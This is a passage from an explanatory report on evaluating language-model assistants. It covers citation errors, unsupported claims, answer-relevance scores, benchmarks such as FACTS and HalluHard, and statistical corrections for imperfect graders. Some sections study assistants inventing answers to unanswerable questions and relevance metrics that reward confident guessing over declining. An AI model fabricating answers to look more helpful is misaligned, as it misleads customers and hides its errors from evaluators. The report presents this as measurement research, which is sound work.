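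In law, research and medicine, models made more mistakes in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this happens because models build on their own earlier errors, which remain in the conversation. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later, too few to explain much of the increase on their own. The follow-up questions may also be harder than the opening ones, which could contribute to the increase. In law, for example, the experimenters instructed the model playing the user to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. In coding, the error rate fell from turn to turn, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conversations narrowing from building something to fixing one function.

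The effect of reasoning before answering also varied. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek's model did no better overall than the ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that more reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more references, which creates more opportunities for error.

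All the models in these results came out between August and December 2025. Newer assistants may do considerably better, so the comparison between the two ways a citation can fail is more useful today than the percentages.

### Wrong citations and unsupported claims

A cited source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. A quick search can show whether the source exists, but checking whether it supports the claim takes longer because someone has to read it. On the research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of failed citations from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of claims without support in the cited source from 83.9% to 29.5%. HalluHard also fails citations that get a detail wrong, so some of the 38.6% were real papers with an error such as the wrong year.

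The two rates overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the rate of failed citations from the overall error rate gives the share of claims that had a correct citation but no support. For Opus 4.5 without search, that is 84.0% − 38.6%, or 45.4%. The last column shows this figure divided by the share of claims with a correct citation.

| Model, research questions | Citation failed | Citation correct, claim unsupported | Unsupported, as a share of claims with correct citations |
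|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |

With search, more than 90% of the citations from both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking were correct. Yet about a quarter of Opus 4.5's correctly cited claims, and half of GPT-5.2-thinking's, went beyond what the source supported. Search removed most of GPT-5.2-thinking's bad citations but hardly changed the share of all its claims that were correctly cited yet unsupported. A working link is poor evidence that a claim is true, and a user who checks only that the source exists will miss most of the remaining errors.

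Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles are easy to get right because they appear in many places online, while the details often appear only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The two models may differ partly because Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. If so, some of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to read, which may not suit a researcher who wants the original paper.

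### When the evidence is a supplied document

A company that builds an assistant on its own documents can skip the web search because it already has the text that should support every claim. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's benchmark judges this kind of support. The benchmark has 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. The requests involve tasks such as summarizing, comparing and explaining, but don't require specialist knowledge or mathematics.

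FACTS Grounding grades each answer as a whole instead of calculating a claim error rate. A model grader reads the document and the answer, and marks the answer as accurate only if every claim is supported by the prompt or needs no support. An answer that doesn't deal with the request also counts as inaccurate, so a model can't score well with a vague sentence or two. In the original version, three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, graded every answer, and the final score was the average of the percentages of answers they marked as accurate.

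This all-or-nothing rule is much harsher on long answers than a claim error rate is. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 5 claims passes 90% of the time, but one with 20 claims passes only 67% of the time. The claim error rate is better for tracking small improvements, while the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is more relevant if a customer may act on any sentence. In practice, the graders are more lenient than the rule. In a comparison with human judgements, each grader passed between 32% and 56% of the unsupported answers.

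True statements can fail this test. In one FACTS request, the user provides a document on how different American courts have treated federal prosecutions over medical marijuana and asks what the First Circuit concluded. If a model added a correct fact about a later case from memory, the answer would fail, because the instructions forbid outside knowledge. Ali and colleagues apply the same rule in a bank, where a true statement from an unapproved source counts as a hallucination because a reviewer must be able to trace every statement to an approved document.

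Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind depend heavily on whether a model follows the instruction to use only the document, and so may not isolate its tendency to make things up. This is a fair objection to using FACTS Grounding as a general measure of hallucination, but it matters less to a bank or an airline, for which an untraceable statement is a problem whatever its cause. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that models may have seen the documents in training. A model could then write a claim from memory and pass because the document happens to contain it, and the score can't show how it would do on a private document. They argue that the comparison between models is still fair because the requests are new and all leading models have trained on large amounts of web text.

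Many business assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the company's documents and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. RAGAS, a toolkit for testing such systems, includes a faithfulness score, which is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. The refund reply would score 4 out of 6, or 0.67, if the system had retrieved the right rule. The score needs no reference answer, so an airline could calculate it for real customers' questions as well as for prepared ones.

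But if the program retrieves the rules for a different type of ticket, the assistant's answer can match those rules exactly and still be wrong for the customer. Fan and colleagues treat this as a retrieval error, separate from hallucination. The customer is misled either way, so the airline also has to check whether the program retrieved the right passages.

Some leaderboards test only summaries. Vectara, an AI company that ranks models by how well their summaries agree with the source, replaced its test documents with a larger and harder set intended to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. As with AA-Omniscience, a model's rates from before and after the change are not comparable. Jacovi and colleagues also note that summary tests leave out much of what people ask for when they supply a document, such as finding a particular fact or comparing two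 options.

### Error rates for workplace documents

Ali and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of work at a global bank. One was drafting credit memos, which assess whether a borrower is likely to repay. People graded the drafts sentence by sentence, because that is how reviewers read and correct them. In the best model's drafts, 1.6% of sentences were unsupported, below the limit of 5%.

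Even a rate of 1.6% amounts to about one unsupported sentence in a 60-sentence memo. If such sentences occur at random, about 62% of memos of that length contain at least one. At the 5% limit, a typical memo would have three. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the reviewer finds them, and on whether they concern important facts, such as the borrower's debts, or minor ones, such as its head office address.

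Ali and colleagues recognise that one sentence may contain several claims, and they recommend checking a sample both by sentence and by claim and comparing the two rates. They describe their rate as the share of assertive sentences (those that state something as fact) that lack support, but their formula divides by all sentences. For the refund reply, the description gives 2 out of 3, or 67%, while the formula gives 2 out of 4, or 50%, because it includes the condolence in the total. A document with many headings, questions or polite phrases would therefore get a lower rate from the formula without being any more reliable.

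The best model also had a citation precision of 88%, against a minimum of 70%. Citation precision here is the share of cited passages that the paragraph citing them uses. The graders accepted a passage if the paragraph reflected any part of it, whereas HalluHard checks whether the source supports the claim. With this lenient grading, a paragraph could take one correct figure from a loan agreement and add an invented one, and the citation would still count as precise. Ali and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a stricter version and citation recall, which usually means the share of statements supported by a citation.

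## Measuring whether an answer addresses the question

Checking each claim in an answer shows whether the claims are true, but not whether they help the person who asked. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who supplies a company's annual financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply has a claim error rate of 0%, but it gives no reasons for the fall. Evaluators therefore measure answer relevance separately.

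Most methods need no reference answer, so an evaluator can start with just a list of users' questions, as Langfuse notes in its guide *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*. Langfuse makes tools for monitoring AI applications.

### Working backwards from the answer

Besides its faithfulness score, the RAGAS toolkit has a widely copied score for answer relevance. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, call an answer relevant if it addresses the question directly and appropriately. They want the score to fall when an answer is incomplete or contains unnecessary information, but to ignore whether it is true. Their idea is that if an answer fits a question well, someone who sees only the answer should be able to work out what the question was. The calculation has three steps:

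1. A model reads the answer and writes several questions that it would fit. The default is now three.
2. An embedding model converts these questions and the user's real question into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A program measures how similar each generated question's embedding is to that of the real question, then averages the results.

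The measure of similarity treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96.

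Suppose a customer asks, "How long do I have to send the death certificate?" The assistant replies that the airline needs it within 90 days of the flight and will then refund the full fare. From this reply, a model might write three questions, with these invented similarities to the real one:

| Generated question | Similarity |
|---|---|
| By when do I need to send in the death certificate? | 0.92 |
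| What is the deadline for the certificate after a flight? | 0.88 |
| How much of the fare will the airline refund? | 0.60 |

The relevance score is (0.92 + 0.88 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.80. The question about the amount lowers the average because the customer didn't ask about the amount.

However, a score of 0.80 has no fixed meaning. In *Response Relevancy*, part of Ragas' current documentation, a direct and complete answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.92. A different embedding model could score the same answer differently. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* criticises RAGAS for giving too little detail about how it calculates its scores, which makes a low score hard to investigate. The score is therefore better for comparing two versions of an assistant under identical settings than for choosing a pass mark.

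### Tests of the RAGAS score

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page, then an ordinary answer and a deliberately incomplete one. Two people chose the more relevant answer in each pair and agreed about 90% of the time. RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer they preferred in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT matched the human choice in 52% of pairs when asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when asked to pick the better answer.

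With only 50 pairs, the true figure for RAGAS could easily be between about 65% and 90%. The pairs also tested only one fault, incompleteness, so the result doesn't show how well the score detects rambling or an answer to a different question. Es and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to pairs whose answers differed only subtly.

Later tests gave worse results. *RAGChecker* (2024) compared several automatic scores with human judgements. *RAG-Zeval* (2025), which reused the data, reports that it covered 280 cases from 10 subject areas. Each case had two systems' answers to the same question, and two people rated one answer against the other on a five-step scale. The RAGAS relevance score had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.12 with people's overall preferences, while the relevance score from TruLens, another toolkit, reached about 0.34. A RAGAS score that compares the answer with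 a reference answer reached 0.48 to 0.57, so scores seem to match human preferences considerably less well when they don't use reference answers.

People in that test judged correctness, completeness and overall quality, but not relevance itself. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so it shouldn't be expected to correlate with judgements of correctness. But Es and colleagues did intend it to detect incomplete answers, and it correlated no better with completeness, at between 0.09 and 0.14.

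Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, tested RAGAS relevance on articles that AI systems had written from videos. Three people rated each article's overall quality from 1 to 5, considering factuality, adequacy, coherence, relevance and fluency. Agreement between the RAGAS and human rankings averaged 0.09 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because the test covered only ten topics and three versions of one system, and relevance was just one of the five qualities behind each rating. Together with the result from *RAGChecker*, it suggests that a RAGAS relevance score shouldn't replace human judgement of an answer's quality.

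### A false answer and a necessary correction

If the assistant tells the customer the deadline is 30 days instead of 90, a model will probably write the same three questions from the reply. The relevance score will then still be about 0.80, even though the customer may give up a valid claim. Es and colleagues excluded truth from the score on purpose, so the calculation isn't at fault, but a high relevance score can mislead anyone who takes it as a sign that the answers are good.

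A correct answer can also score badly. Suppose a customer asks, "How do I claim my free change on a Saver ticket?" but the airline doesn't allow changes to Saver tickets. A helpful assistant would say so. From that reply, a model would probably write "Can I change a Saver ticket?", which is related to the customer's question but asks something else. A bad assistant might invent a procedure for claiming the change, and the model would then recover the customer's question almost word for word. The invented procedure would therefore probably score higher than the correction. The size of the difference depends on the embedding model, so an evaluator should include some questions with false premises and look at their scores separately.

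### The share of relevant statements

Other toolkits split the answer into statements, as in claim-by-claim checking, and have a model judge whether each one is relevant to the question. The score is the fraction of statements judged relevant. This score is easier to inspect than a RAGAS score because the evaluator can see which statements the model judged irrelevant.

The score depends on how the evaluator counts ambiguous statements. Suppose a reply has four statements, of which two answer the question, one is ambiguous and one is off the subject. The score is 75% if the ambiguous statement counts in full, 58% if it counts for 0.3 of a statement, and 50% if it counts for nothing. The toolkit from AX Foundry counts ambiguous statements in full by default. It also has a strict mode that accepts only statements that answer the question directly, whereas its default mode accepts closely related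 and helpful information too. Only the default mode would count the assistant's remark about a full refund as relevant to a question about the deadline. Two relevance rates from the same toolkit may therefore not be comparable.

The share of relevant statements also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. In an example from the RAGAS documentation, the question is where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" omits the capital but scores 100%, because its only statement is relevant. The RAGAS method should give it a lower score, because the questions a model writes from that answer will all be about location.

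This method also counts a false statement about the deadline as relevant. It is more likely than RAGAS to accept a correction of a false premise, because the model reads the question and reply together and can connect "Saver tickets can't be changed" to a request for a free change. Under a strict rule, the model might still reject the correction for not explaining how to claim the change. No widely used test seems to compare this method with human judgement, so an evaluator who adopts it should run one.

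### Coverage of essential facts

Both methods so far measure only what the answer contains. To measure what it leaves out, somebody has to list what a good answer needs. Recall uses the same idea to check long answers, and people who evaluate search systems have used it for decades. In TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST, the items on the list are called nuggets. Martin and colleagues describe one version, ARGUE, in which each nugget is a question with its answer, and nugget coverage is the share of these questions that the text answers correctly.

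A false deadline lowers coverage because the reply fails to answer the nugget about the deadline. A correction can also get full credit if the person who wrote the list included it. For the customer who wants a free change, the only essential fact might be that Saver tickets can't be changed. But coverage ignores false statements on other matters, so an assistant could include every essential fact along with twenty invented claims and still get 100%.

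Martin and colleagues tested nugget coverage on RAGTIME, a 2025 TREC task in which systems write reports from documents in several languages. People had already judged whether each report answered the nugget questions. The ranking of systems by automated ARGUE scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.55 with the ranking from these human judgements, so about 77% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings, assuming no ties. Martin and colleagues' own measure, which checks for short factual claims instead of question-and-answer pairs, reached 0.78, or about 89% of pairs.

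Neither result held in every test. On the ten video topics, ARGUE's coverage did not correlate with ratings of overall quality, while the claim-based measure had a tau of 0.67. On a second set of articles written from videos, even the claim-based measure had a slightly negative tau, −0.20. Coverage seems to work well when the list is good and the task is close to answering the questions on it. It is less dependable as a measure of overall quality, which also depends on things a list of facts doesn't include.

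The main disadvantage is the work of listing the essential facts for each question. An airline can do this for a few hundred test questions, but not for everything its customers ask on a given day. It could use the lists to test the assistant before release, then watch for changes with a measure that takes less work.

### Two verdicts on one answer

FACTS Multimodal, the part of Google's FACTS benchmarks that covers images, measures coverage and false statements together. Cheng and colleagues collected 1,522 questions about photographs, charts and other pictures. For each one, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked which were essential. A model grader then gives two verdicts on an answer:

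- Coverage: the answer includes the essential facts.
- No contradiction: nothing in it conflicts with the listed facts, the image or common knowledge.

An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and makes no factual mistakes. In one example, a user requests a detailed description of a mural showing the first nine letters of the alphabet, with "HI" picked out in yellow. A model's answer covers all four essential facts but describes the artist's signature as small white text on the mural, when the name is in black below it. The answer fails because of this one mistake. The mistake would harm few users, but under this rule it counts the same as a wrong dose on a medicine label.

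Another question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and what year "it was introduced". The list of essential facts gives 1949. The answer names the locomotive correctly but dates the model line to 1939 and says this engine was built in 1945. The grader credits it with one of the two essential facts and records a contradiction. But "introduced" could refer to the model line, the engine or its entry into service, so the question may be partly at fault. Like short reference answers, lists of essential facts need checking before use.

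Cheng and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with people's, but they don't report how many answers they used. The share of essential facts that the grader found in each answer had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the share that people found. They then set the pass mark for coverage at half the essential facts, so an answer can pass without being complete. The grader passed only 64% of the answers that people passed, so it probably understates coverage. It did better on contradictions, finding 78% of the answers in which people had marked one. But people saw no contradiction in 37% of the answers that the grader failed for having one.

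### Failing answers that miss the request

In FACTS Grounding, models answer from a supplied document, and an answer can get credit for factual accuracy only if it addresses the request. Grader models judge whether it does. The reply about the company's third quarter fails this test, as does a summary of the advantages and disadvantages of wind power that says only that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

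In the original version, an answer failed the gate only if all three graders rejected it. Jacovi and colleagues put the effect at 1% to 5% of the final score. The average scores of the nine models they tested fell by between 0.4 and 2.9 points:

| Model | Before the gate | After the gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
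| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

The gate barely changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental took first place from Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the two had been only 0.2 points apart, well within the margin of error.

This might mean that the models rarely failed to address a request, or that the graders seldom detected such failures. The validation results support the second explanation. Jacovi and colleagues tested the graders on 450 answers that people had labelled. The published error rates imply that 150 of the answers belonged to one class and 300 to the other. The smaller class must be the answers that did not address the request, since otherwise each grader would have rejected most of the good answers and scores would have fallen much further. On this reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 37%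 of the bad answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26% and GPT-4o 19%. They also rejected between 5% and 16% of the good ones.

A grader that passed everything would have been right on 67% of those answers, and the three graders were right on 67% to 70%. Because the gate needed a unanimous vote to reject an answer, it could have caught at most the 19% that GPT-4o caught. Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity so that the benchmark would mainly measure support in the document and exclude only the worst answers. A weak gate is defensible for that purpose, but it would be nearly useless to an airline that wants to know how often its assistant dodges questions.

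Giving the graders the document as well as the request made them miss even more bad answers. The revised benchmark uses two newer graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, for both parts of the test. Cheng and colleagues report how well these two judge whether the document supports an answer, but not how well they detect answers that fail to address the request.

Grading relevance directly can probably work much better than it did here, given clearer instructions and stronger models. Snowflake, a data company, tested such a grader on the question set HotpotQA and describes its graders' agreement with human labels as ranging from high moderate to substantial. The instructions in Langfuse's guide are stricter than a request for a "sufficient" answer. Under them, an answer fails if it addresses a related but different question or only part of a question with several parts, and the grader has to ignore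 style, length and truth. Such a grader would pass an answer that confidently states the wrong deadline, so it has to be combined with a factual check. An answer that corrects a false premise should pass if the instructions explicitly allow it, but a grader that reads "the specific question asked" literally could fail it.

### When the right response is not to answer

The reply "I don't know" doesn't address the question, and it fails under Langfuse's instructions even when the model was right to decline. The company argues that if refusals counted as relevant, an assistant could become steadily more cautious without any change in its relevance score. It recommends recording refusals under a separate score so that the increased caution is visible.

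RAGAS is less clear about how it scores evasive or noncommittal answers. The 2023 paper has no rule for them, and the current documentation page doesn't mention them. But Langfuse reports that the toolkit gives them a score of 0. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation with instructions copied from RAGAS, describes the same rule, under which the score becomes 0 if the answer is flagged as noncommittal in every attempt at writing a question. A prompt on GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* page, apparently also from RAGAS, gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples of noncommittal answers.

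Giving declined answers a relevance score of 0 conflicts with scoring rules that penalise wrong answers more than declined ones. Suppose every answer, right or wrong, gets a relevance score of 0.9. Model A, from the earlier comparison of scoring rules, answered 950 of 1,000 questions and got 350 wrong, so its average relevance is about 0.86. Model B answered 460 and got 60 wrong, so its average is about 0.41, even though it has the better net score. The relevance score rewards guessing even more than ordinary accuracy does, because a wrong guess gets 0.9 and "I don't know" gets 0. A developer who selects models by this score alone will tend to choose the ones that guess.

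The hedged answers that Yona and colleagues recommend may also get inconsistent scores. One run of the RAGAS procedure might flag "It's probably 90 days, but I'm not sure" as noncommittal every time and score it 0, while another might treat it as an ordinary answer and score it 0.8 or more. An evaluator who uses the score on an assistant that expresses doubt should check how it rates a few hedged replies.

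Relevance scoring can reasonably give a refusal no credit when the assistant could have answered, since the customer still needs the information. This scoring is a problem when the assistant can't or shouldn't answer the question. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) criticizes most evaluation methods for assistants that search a set of documents, including RAGAS, for using only questions that the documents can answer. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends explicitly testing both answerable and unanswerable questions, and treats correct refusal as a separate quality.

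An invented example shows why the two kinds of question need separate scores. An airline has 1,000 test questions, and its fare rules answer 900 of them. The assistant addresses 840 of the 900. Of the other 100 questions, it declines 80 and makes up answers to 20. After a change to its instructions, it makes up answers to all 100:

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All questions: share that the assistant addresses | 86% | 94% |
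| Answerable questions: share that the assistant addresses | 93% | 93% |
| Unanswerable questions: share that the assistant declines | 80% | 0% |

The overall relevance rate improves by 8 points only because the assistant invents 80 more answers. Commey describes a similar hypothetical case in which an instruction to be more helpful leads an assistant to answer confidently without enough evidence. In a small experiment, Commey also found that adding general rules to the user's prompt reduced the number of document-based tasks passed by one open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 26 out of 30 to 9. Those tasks tested citations and content, not relevance, but the drop is a good reason to repeat every test after a change meant to improve only one thing.

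### Reporting relevance and errors together

An assistant that says more is likely to cover more of what the user needs and also to make more mistakes. The results of FACTS Multimodal show this among the leading models of 2025. Cheng and colleagues observe that Gemini models had the highest coverage, while GPT models had the fewest answers with contradictions. The last two columns are calculated from their published figures:

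| Model | Coverage | No contradiction | Passes both | Covers the facts but has a contradiction | No contradiction but lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% |

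Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are only 2 points apart on the combined score, each with a margin of error of over 3 points, but their answers fail in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro more often covered the essential facts but included something false, while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions but left out essential facts. GPT-5's pattern may be safer for someone who can't check the answer, since a missing fact is usually easier to notice than a false detail, but someone who will check every fact anyway may prefer Gemini's.

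Across all 15 models in the test, those with higher coverage tended to have fewer contradictions, with a correlation of about 0.5. Grok 4, for example, was worse than GPT-5 on both measures. The trade-off between coverage and contradictions seems to appear mainly among models that are otherwise about equally capable.

A single score that requires both verdicts stops a model from winning with vague answers or long, careless ones, but it doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 differ. F1 has the same weakness because swapping an answer's precision and recall doesn't change it. Martin and colleagues use F1 in their method and recommend always publishing precision and recall with it.

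Even the two FACTS verdicts don't separate refusals from vague answers. Either kind of reply can lack the essential facts without contradicting any, so GPT-5's 20.6% may include some of each. FACTS Parametric, the memory test, avoids this problem by reporting how often a model declines to answer. For questions its rules cover, an airline could likewise count refusals first, then sort the other replies by whether they include the essential facts and whether they contain anything false. It would count refusals of questions outside the rules separately, because those refusals are correct.

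## Checking the grader

Every score discussed so far depends on a person or a model to judge the answers, and both make mistakes. In Wei and colleagues' check of SimpleQA, the automatic grader was mistaken about more than a quarter of the answers it marked wrong. A grader that wrongly fails one in ten correct answers would give an assistant that made no errors an error rate of 10%. Evaluators need to know how often the grader fails correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

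### Comparing a grader with people

The usual check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers or claims that the grader has judged, including some from every model in the comparison.
2. Have at least two people label each one independently, without seeing the grader's verdict.
3. Measure how often the people agree, then have them settle their differences.
4. Compare the grader's verdicts with the settled labels.
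5. Report the share of real errors that the grader catches and, separately, the share of sound answers that it passes.

For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues compared three automatic graders with the two postgraduates who had checked about 120 claims by hand, using the labels on which both people agreed:

| Comparison | Is the citation correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
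| HalluHard's grader with the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

With 120 claims, an agreement of 87.9% could easily reflect a true figure from 82% to 94%. The uncertainty is even greater because the claims come from only ten answers, all in one subject. The sample is large enough to rule out a useless grader, but HalluHard's grader beat the OpenAI model by only about four claims, which is too few to show that it is better.

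Some of the disagreements were about how strict the standard should be. One of the two people wanted a claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted a paraphrase. The grader was inconsistent in the same way. It rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the book didn't contain the claim's sample classroom questions, although the people accepted it. It also failed a citation that gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. Clearer instructions could settle many such cases before labelling starts.

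In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the grader's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those about citations and 86% of those about support. The reviewer saw the grader's decisions first, which probably raised agreement. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for medicine or coding.

### What overall agreement hides

Overall agreement can look good when nearly all the answers are of one kind. On the research questions, HalluHard's grader marked 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims as unsupported. If that figure is accurate, a grader that failed every claim without reading it would be right 84% of the time.

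Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a grader each fail half the claims, they will agree on 50% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 87.9% gives a kappa of 0.76. If each fails 84%, chance agreement is 73%, and the same 87.9% gives a kappa of 0.55.

Kappa still doesn't show which kind of mistake the grader makes. The graders for the revised FACTS Grounding show why that matters. Cheng and colleagues compared several candidates with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which were supported by the document. The two middle columns are calculated from the published figures:

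| Grader | Overall agreement | Supported answers passed | Unsupported answers caught | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original instructions | 81% | 99% | 15% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 76% | 83% | 49% | 65 |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 72% | 73% | 68% | 65 |
| Passing every answer | 79% | 100% | 0% | 44 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall agreement, but it missed 85% of the unsupported answers. Cheng and colleagues chose the other two models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for identifying supported and unsupported answers, so a grader can't score high by passing nearly everything.

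In FACTS Multimodal, the grader's macro F1 was 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions. It was mainly too strict on coverage. Its errors on contradictions were more balanced, as it missed 22% of the answers that contained a contradiction and wrongly flagged 18% of those that didn't.

The choice between two graders may depend on which mistake costs more. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked models for a biography of himself, marked the false statements, and tested whether five graders could find them. He gave each grader a list of all the false statements he had seen in any biography:

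| Grader | Share of its flags that were right | Share of known errors it found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |

Gemini 3 Pro would suit an automatic count of errors, since it almost never raised a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.5 might be slightly better at picking out passages for a person to check, because it missed fewer errors. But all five models had an easier task than most graders do, because they only had to match a text against a list, and they couldn't detect a false statement that wasn't on it. Gemini 3 Pro's own biography of Monperrus contained four errors, so its success as a grader depended on having the list. Monperrus was also the only person who labelled the biographies, so there is no measure of agreement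 between human labellers.

### Correcting an error rate

An evaluator who knows how often a grader misses real errors and how often it flags sound answers can use a simple formula to correct the error rate it reports. For example, a grader might flag 20% of an airline assistant's answers as wrong, while a comparison with human judgments shows that it catches 85% of real errors and passes 90% of sound answers.

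Let e be the true error rate, f the share of answers flagged, r the share of real errors caught, and p the share of sound answers passed. The flagged answers are the real errors that the grader catches plus the sound answers that it wrongly fails:

f = e × r + (1 − e) × (1 − p)

Solving for e gives:

e = (f + p − 1) / (r + p − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%

At these rates, about 133 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and 867 are sound. The grader flags 113 of the wrong answers and 87 of the sound ones, so more than two fifths of its 200 flags are false alarms.

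Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. They point out that the direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. This airline's grader overstates the error rate when the true rate is below 40% and understates it when the true rate is higher. As the assistant improves, false alarms make up a larger share of what the grader flags, and the reported rate can never fall much below 10%.

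### Adding the uncertainty

The corrected 13.3% is uncertain for two reasons. The airline graded only a sample of possible answers, and it estimated the grader's error rates from a smaller sample that people labelled. If n is the number of graded answers, and people labelled m₁ wrong answers and m₂ sound ones, the approximate 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/n + e² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − e)² × p(1 − p)/m₂] / (r + p − 1)

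With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the margin of error is 7.7 points, so the true rate is probably between about 6% and 21%. An adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples moves this range to about 4% to 20%. If the airline ignored the grader's mistakes, it would report 20% with a margin of only 2.5 points, and that range would exclude the best estimate.

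Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 sound answers, because a small change in p affects the verdicts on a large majority of the assistant's answers. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the airline would use about 47 wrong answers and 153 sound ones, which would reduce the margin to 6.7 points. The airline can't know which answers are wrong before people label them, so it would need a pool of labelled answers from earlier tests.

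If people have to label 200 answers anyway, the airline could draw those 200 at random, count the errors and do without the grader. With a true error rate of 13.3%, the margin would be 4.7 points, smaller than with either version of the correction. By Lee and colleagues' formula, even with unlimited answers to grade, the grader would have to be right about 91% of the time on both wrong and sound answers for the correction to give a smaller margin at this error rate. At a true error rate of 5%, it would have to be right about 96% of the time.

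Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. None was good enough to beat human labels alone, though the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The 95% intervals for the corrected estimates on Chatbot Arena contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

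The airline can improve its estimate by combining the human labels with the grader's. Suppose people find errors in 13% of 200 randomly chosen answers. The grader flagged 23% of those answers but only 20% of all 1,000, so the sample was probably a little worse than the rest. The airline can therefore subtract part of the 3-point difference from the human figure. Subtracting half gives 11.5%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. PPI++, a method of this kind, uses a formula to set the fraction, which approaches zero for a poor grader, so that the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

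### When a correction makes a comparison worse

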